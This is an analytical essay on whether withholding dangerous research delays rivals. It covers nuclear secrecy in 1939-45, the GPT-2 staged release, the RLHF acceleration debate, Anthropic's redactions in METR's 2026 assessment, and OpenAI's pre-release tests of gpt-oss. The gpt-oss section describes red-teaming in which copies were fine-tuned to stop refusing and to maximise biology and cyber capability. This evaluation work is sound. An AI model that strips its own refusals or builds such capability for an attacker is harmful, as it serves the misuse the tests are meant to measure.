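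On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington that had done related work promised support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

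Joliot's group cabled back that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already told the press about the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. Joliot replied that he wanted to publish now.

Weart gives several other reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues expected somebody to break the pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees were promoting it, and they feared losing the credit for their discoveries and the money for research on nuclear power. They also expected the private manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union, where scientists surely knew about chain reactions anyway. And they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

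The French physicists' fear of leaks was sensible, and so was their doubt about a bomb, given what physicists knew in 1939. But they overestimated how replaceable they were. They thought laboratories everywhere were working hard on the question. Weart finds that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, and that the Columbia group was willing to delay publication if the French did. Fermi's letter had given them the opposite impression. If he or Bohr had written to them about the plan to delay, they might have found it more plausible.

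Joliot's group published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on April 22 (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programs in both countries. Somebody in Germany would probably have approached the government eventually, since German chemists had discovered fission and Ord thinks the chain reaction was very easy to discover after that. The paper brought that approach forward, by an amount nobody can now measure.

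### What American physicists withheld

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper, in which he had calculated that a reactor would probably work. He then tried to keep a finding about graphite from being published.

Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so pure graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, also asked Fermi to keep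 the result secret, and he did.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. Physicists had achieved the kind of secrecy that Bohr, Pegram and others had doubted was possible a year earlier, though by then Germany was defeating France and Breit needed agreement in only one country.

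German physicists meanwhile rejected graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured carbon's absorption at 7.5 millibarns, plus or minus 1 (the unit expresses how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron). A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Because the measurement left almost no margin, the Germans relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Weart argues that the American figure could have changed the direction of their work, and that publishing it might conceivably even have changed the course of the war. Ord likewise calls the mistaken measurement a surprisingly important stumbling block.

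Park, Herzele and Koeth disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated Bothe's result with modern data and found that he was wrong about carbon, whose true neutron absorption is about 3.2 millibarns, but right about the graphite he could get. German graphite contained so much boron, which absorbs neutrons, that its absorption was 7.7 millibarns, and a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. The best American graphite reached 4.1, mainly because its makers had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had received no American coke since January 1940 and needed its own for steel. Another German physicist detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. When army officials reviewed the program in February 1942, they knew the sample had been impure but thought it practically impossible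 to make anything purer.

If this is right, German physicists would have learned something about carbon from Fermi's paper but would still have needed better coke. They would have had almost two more years to look for it, so withholding the paper may still have lowered the chance of a German reactor, though by much less than the popular story implies. They might also have missed the paper. Ord reports that Soviet physicists published accurate data on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the data seem to have gone unnoticed in the countries that could have used them. A paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to overlook.

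How long secrecy delays a rival also depends on the rival. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out how a reactor could produce the element now called plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. According to Ord's dates, German scientists had the same idea in July, so the secret held them back by two months at most. Soviet scientists learned of it only in 1943, through espionage.

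### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear program. According to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the letter may not have made a difference by itself. Moscow already had better evidence from a spy in London, who had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). The censorship therefore helped a rival, but probably not by much.

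Trying to retract information can be just as revealing. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report. The first release contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stall a reactor. Officials had meant to keep this secret and cut the sentence from the second release. As Ord recounts, Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the cut alerted them to the problem's importance.

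### The race against a German bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. This was a form of inevitability argument. If the enemy will soon have the weapon whatever we do, building our own adds little danger and gives us a deterrent. The argument is sound only if the enemy is close to building the weapon.

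In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German program. He had assumed that German scientists were as well informed as he was, which was roughly true, but he was wrong about what the Germans would do with that knowledge. That same year the German authorities decided not to attempt a crash program. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, reports the historian Mark Walker's finding that neither the authorities nor their scientists believed anyone could develop nuclear weapons in time for a war they expected to win quickly.

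The Allies could not have known this in 1942. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress, and had told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely but could not treat the question as settled while real doubts remained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

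In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed Allied troops to seize German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg. The German scientists there wouldn't talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, found many of their papers, according to HistoryNet. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

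The Nuclear Museum quotes Groves as saying that "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", the Americans had to assume that Germany was making a full effort. Since a German bomb would have been catastrophic, even a small chance of one justified spending heavily on an American bomb. But it is very hard to prove that a secret program doesn't exist, so under Groves's rule the Americans could hardly have stopped before Germany's defeat. They were also slow to look for proof. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) records that Groves took charge of atomic intelligence only in the summer of 1943, and Ord finds it surprising how little the Allies spied on the German program before then. The United States spent about half of its money for the bomb in 1944, after the British had reached their conclusion.

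Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. Wellerstein writes that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, and notes that other factors may have contributed to his decision.

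In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, Rotblat described why others stayed. Most often they cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their predictions would come true before they debated the bomb's use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. None of these reasons depended on a German rival, so news from Strasbourg could not have changed these scientists' minds.

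His departure can hardly have slowed a project that employed thousands of scientists. He might have influenced some of them, and Glover thought that this kind of side effect could justify a refusal. But the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on this episode and the later "missile gap", argues that the main effect of such mistakes was to speed up dangerous developments. The Soviet program is good evidence for this. Soviet scientists corrected their reactor designs with stolen American and British research, and Ord writes that the Soviet government expanded the program immediately after Hiroshima, which had proved that a bomb was feasible. American officials then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviets. They thought 1953 was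 the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, and Houghton describes their shock when they learned in September 1949 that the Soviets had already tested one. Discounting every alarming forecast would therefore have been no safer than believing them all.

### Technologies that people held back

By Ord's count, all five major powers tried to develop an atomic bomb during the war, which might suggest that people will always build a technology if it is possible and valuable enough. Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that looks for technologies that people chose not to pursue. She also wrote a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on whether Szilard had predicted nuclear weapons years ahead and acted successfully to reduce the risk (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

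AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Germany's decision in 1942 would not qualify, since the reasons were cost and time. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on Jeffrey Heninger's studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance to cool the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

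These cases disprove the claim that nobody resists a valuable technology. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers looked for examples of it rather than sampling tempting technologies at random. The estimates of what people gave up are also uncertain, since nobody has tried geoengineering on a large scale. A government that decides against cooling the planet also doesn't have to fear that a rival will use the technology to win a war, whereas the Allies had that fear about the bomb.

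Delaying a technology is also different from abandoning it. France built a large nuclear power industry while other countries hesitated, and British researchers began infecting volunteers with the coronavirus in trials in 2021. By then the first vaccines were already in use, so the delay had removed much of the reason for the trials. A delay could also have been enough for Szilard, who feared that Hitler would get a bomb, because Germany surrendered in May 1945.

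## GPT-2 and the publication of AI research

In February 2019, the AI company OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2 and met the objection that others would soon have it anyway. Szilard had met the same objection eighty years earlier, when he asked Joliot to hold back his work on fission. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in fairly coherent English, but it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

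The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights. OpenAI described it in a paper and released a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but argued that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. Since OpenAI claimed only that it could delay the model's spread, pointing out that others could copy GPT-2 was not enough to refute its argument.

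In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It released a model with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model on November 5, as The Next Web reported in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that many critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code for building it. They reasoned that malicious people could easily make their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University set out to show how easily GPT-2 could be copied. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen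 and colleagues) reports that the students reproduced many of GPT-2's results without previous experience in language modeling. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided computing for the work. The students published their 1.5-billion-parameter model soon after OpenAI's August release.

### What the delay changed

The critics were right that others could copy GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But at the time of that month's release, nobody had published a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. One independent developer trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model but decided not to release it, even though he thought it was weaker than the original. An argument from replaceability requires that others be willing to publish a model as well as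 able to build it.

OpenAI's caution also became a baseline for other developers. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the Grover team explicitly adopted staged release. AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model, explaining that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. Anyone who argued in February that withholding the full GPT-2 model would change nothing because others would publish had overlooked how it would affect what those others released.

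Even the Brown replication depended partly on what others had chosen to publish. The students adapted Grover's code and used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. They showed that people could rebuild GPT-2 with those materials, but their success is weaker evidence about what would have happened if everyone had been more secretive.

Withholding GPT-2 therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months, from February to August. OpenAI's further wait until November probably changed little. OpenAI noted that others had released larger models in the meantime, and said it had kept to its plan in order to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

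During those months, a team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model released in May, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model released in August, and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. This was a marginal-risk argument that used OpenAI's own August release as the baseline. Measured against the May release, the increase was more than four times as large.

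Defenses improved less. OpenAI built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's output, but judged this rate too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 articles are synthetic and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 genuine ones, so most of its alarms will be false.

OpenAI also reported in November that it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it could not know of every threat. This is weak evidence for either side, because OpenAI had until then released only the smaller models. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the delay had worked, that GPT-2 was not much use to criminals, or that their use of it had gone unnoticed. If the model was nearly harmless, the delay could have prevented only a little harm. The episode is better evidence about how developers respond to one another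 than about how much harm a delay can prevent.

Over a longer period, the critics' forecast was correct. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training a model of GPT-2's quality cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 by January 2026. No company could have kept such a model scarce for seven years by withholding its own copy, but OpenAI had asked only for a delay of months.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the original announcement and later moved to Anthropic. Clark's lesson was that people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when, which is a serious problem if they use the forecast to justify policy now. He was especially wary of giving governments new powers because they seldom give them back, and Willison quotes him comparing policy to a ratchet. This is an irreversibility argument for caution about regulation, and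 it applies less to a company's voluntary delay, which the company can end whenever it likes.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, wanted a way to decide such cases without assuming that AI resembles computer security. Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers do harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it.

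For attackers, the framework first covers how likely they are to get the knowledge without the publication, which it calls *counterfactual possession*. They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. The framework then covers whether attackers could use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and further expertise.

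Together these questions imply that publication most helps people of middling ability. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of amateurs could use a paper's result and none would have discovered it anyway. For organized criminals the figures are 60% and 10%, and for hostile states they are 100% and 95%. If everyone who could discover the result could also use it, publication gives the capability to an extra 1% of amateurs, 50% of criminal groups and 5% of states. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, which in this example would make secrecy seem nearly pointless.

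What researchers publish also shifts the zone. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training. By publishing the GPT-2 paper without the full weights, OpenAI helped capable teams like the one at Brown more than it helped spammers who only wanted to run a program.

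Defenders may also already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. The framework's other factors are how many people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. These factors favor publishing software flaws, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, and somebody else would probably have found the flaw. The case for publishing is weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

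Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks than the software. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, they exploited the fact that people recognize one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only deliberate misuse, so research that helps attackers more might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

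Researchers often say that a publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument from their framework and think researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A shared norm could change what other researchers publish, though the field can't control what an attacker discovers independently. If ten groups have the same dangerous result and each publishes because it expects the other nine to, the result becomes public even though the ten could have kept it secret.

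However, a group may be unable to influence the other nine. Not publishing then prevents no harm and may deprive defenders of useful work, much as Parfit's unneeded fifth rescuer wastes his effort by joining the four. Shevlane and Dafoe's question suits a journal, a professional body or a laboratory that others imitate. AI21's decision suggests that OpenAI was such a laboratory in 2019. An unknown researcher should still estimate what the others will do.

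### Did research on human feedback speed up AI?

Research can also do harm by making powerful AI arrive before people are ready for it, even if it doesn't help any attacker. The best-documented dispute about this concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). With this method, developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers developed RLHF as a step toward making AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots more useful and therefore more profitable.

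Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and that RLHF's growing commercial value made it increasingly overdetermined that somebody would develop it. He also thought that slowing progress at one time would speed it up later, cancelling much of the delay. His "wild guess" was that his work from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

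A commenter on the post replied that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, owed most of its success to RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and said it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that others would have done the same work soon. Between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other leading laboratory to build its own RLHF system, and many of the same people worked there.

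Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it much easier to try, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He said people would have found out when the next model appeared. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done something equally good without the earlier research. The commenter objected that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had warned him about the commercial effects. A replacement who shares the actor's concerns is weak evidence that the outcome was inevitable, because the same argument might have persuaded both to hold back.

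In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically with users, and some commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano's critic took the behavior as a sign that the simpler techniques could not produce a marketable product. One reply was that Microsoft had just applied them badly. The commenters were guessing at how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the case did little to resolve the disagreement.

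The two came closer once they put numbers on their claims. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that acceptable and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment was. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks.

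Whether the research was worthwhile depends on which estimate is right. Suppose, for illustration, that RLHF research lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that every four weeks of lost preparation raises it by the same amount. If the research sped up AI by three days, it added only about 0.01 points of risk and was clearly good. At four weeks the harm equals the benefit, and at eight weeks it is twice the benefit. Neither effect is known, and a week lost in 2018 may matter less than a week lost just before dangerous systems arrive. Christiano made this last point himself, noting that few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018.

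Another commenter argued that replaceability undermined the defense. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a better way, has value even if it would have happened eventually, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. He was right that the dilemma is false, but the objection exposes a common inconsistency. A researcher who discounts the harm of a discovery because others were six months behind can count only six months' worth of the benefit, plus whatever he did better than they would have.

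### Evidence that could help competitors

In 2026 the same worry about acceleration led Anthropic to withhold evidence about how fast it was progressing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on performance, computing and staffing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

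Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that information had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. Rival developers can apply a new result almost at once, so they are in the Goldilocks zone for anything they have not yet discovered. Hints also help rivals more as research speeds up. At twice the earlier pace, saving one month gives a rival what used to be two months of progress. But the reason holds only if rivals would not soon find the same things themselves, and Amodei, Anthropic's head, assumes that they are close behind when he argues against stopping. Both claims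 can be true, since a lead of a few weeks might still be worth protecting, but a short lead justifies only a short period of secrecy. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

The public lost a good deal when Anthropic removed evidence, because the central estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry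 over to messier work. A speed-up of 1.1 would hardly matter to a legislator, while one of 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress at the earlier pace every year. Readers need the removed evidence to judge which figure is closer to the truth, although METR warns that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

Access for an outside evaluator makes up for part of this loss. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models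 was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that the speedup was below two. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey.

Still, the public has to trust METR's reading of documents that nobody else outside the company can check. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the redacted evidence after a fixed period, when competitors would have learned most of it anyway. Waiting has option value for the company, since it can lift a redaction at any time. But legislators may have to decide on rules for automated research before then, and they cannot revisit those decisions as easily as a company can release a document. Letting a government agency read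 the full evidence now would help legislators without giving it to Anthropic's rivals, if the agency could keep it secret.

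## The release of gpt-oss: what one more open model adds

People who argued about GPT-2 and RLHF mostly had to guess what one publication had added. In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a way to gather evidence on that question for open-weight models. The method is to assess how much misuse open models add, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their method can also produce results that count against openness.

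Their framework has six steps. They illustrate it with two threats, one of which is the use of AI to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of people who have not consented:

1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. The culprits here are mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 with simpler AI.
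3. List the existing defenses. Social media platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the result, people with no technical skill can use it. Companies can block such requests to their closed models. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which open models had already led to harm.
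5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Many image models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is not realistic. Authorities and platforms can still act against models tailored to make these images, and against the images themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. People will probably go on misusing the models that are already public, even if later models have better safeguards, and some will share images on encrypted platforms that nobody moderates.

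Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but little risk from attackers who search automatically for flaws in software. Those attackers already had free tools, there was no evidence that they had succeeded in using open models for this, and defenders could run the same models on their own code. Nobody can recall a released open model in either case, so irreversibility alone did not determine how much risk was added. The low estimate for software also depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so the 2024 estimate is a poor guide to the risk from a model released in 2026.

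The same researchers then applied their six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. By their scoring, four of the studies offered no evidence of marginal risk. One, on biological weapons, had not established how much risk already existed. Open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the internet. Kapoor and colleagues say that a study with such gaps isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. The gaps also don't show that the risk is low, so a developer can't cite them as evidence that a release is safe.

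A developer can't use the framework alone to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The US government took a similar approach. A 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. NTIA compared open weights with closed models and with existing technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The government could then still restrict later models, but it could not recall any that developers released in the meantime. Experts did not agree on policy, but the *International AI Safety Report*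 (January 2025) describes a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, the measure NTIA had used.

### What OpenAI tested

On August 5, 2025, six years after the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company tried to answer before the release. The first, about absolute risk, was whether attackers could train the larger model to a dangerous level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

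OpenAI defines the dangerous level in its *safety framework*, the published policy that sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of capability. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond the help they would have had anyway. In early 2024, two studies found that language models added little to what attackers could learn from the internet. By July 2025, however, OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

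*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI ran the test. Developers had previously reported mostly how often an open model refused dangerous requests before any fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues instead assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make one copy as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity, and tested versions that no longer refused dangerous requests.

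They compared the biology copy with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the results of four tests.

| Test | Against the open models | Against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (obscure practical know-how) | About equal to Kimi K2 | 1 point higher | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
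| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower | Above the estimated expert score of 20% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published laboratory procedures) | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower | Below the expert threshold of 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished laboratory procedures) | Clearly above all three | Lower | Below the expert threshold of 36.4% |

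The one-point lead over o3 means little. OpenAI tested the release version for the model card, whereas Wallace and colleagues had used a nearly finished one, and in their tests o3 came first on Tacit Knowledge too.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the biology copy scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

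The copy of gpt-oss trained for cybersecurity practiced on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. On professional-level puzzles it did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, though the difference could have been chance, and it scored 3 points below o3. Neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

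"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

### How the design affects the result

Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Suppose that gpt-oss scores 70 after training and a rival scores 66 without it. If the same training would have raised the rival to 69, the release adds 1 point, not 4. This bias strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because the company found only small differences despite it. The extra training doesn't explain the result on TroubleshootingBench, though, because gpt-oss beat all three rivals there even without it.

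Other features of the training could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not restore the hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. An attacker who did these things better might make gpt-oss more dangerous. This possibility weakens the claim that gpt-oss stays below High more than it weakens the comparison with other open models, since the attacker could probably improve those as well. OpenAI also left some richer actors out of its test. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

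Random error also makes it easier to conclude that gpt-oss adds nothing. Some of the scores are uncertain by several percentage points, and a developer can report that two models are equivalent when the test was too imprecise to show which is better.

All of these scores are proxies for harm, which nobody can measure directly. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so high scores probably overstate what a novice could achieve. But it's hard to say whether a gap between two models' scores overstates or understates the difference in harm. Three extra points might not help a novice at all, or they might cover the one step he was stuck on.

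Test scores also leave out the cost of using a model, so the study probably understates what gpt-oss added. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, over eight times as many. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, found that gpt-oss-120b also generated less text than Kimi K2 on the same benchmarks. The attacker whom Wallace and colleagues imagined could afford either model. A poorer attacker might be able to run only gpt-oss, so a bigger model with similar scores would not be equivalent for him.

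Mowshowitz thinks the main harm from the release is that other developers can train their own models on the output of gpt-oss, including its unfiltered reasoning, and can learn from it how OpenAI trains its models. He expected this to help Chinese companies catch up and called the release a huge mistake even if the danger from misuse was zero. The best counterargument, which he also gave, is that nobody will build on gpt-oss if it isn't good enough. OpenAI's tests can't settle this, because OpenAI tested what attackers could do with the model, not what competitors could learn from it. Kimi K2 doesn't settle it either, since another company's model reveals little about OpenAI's methods.

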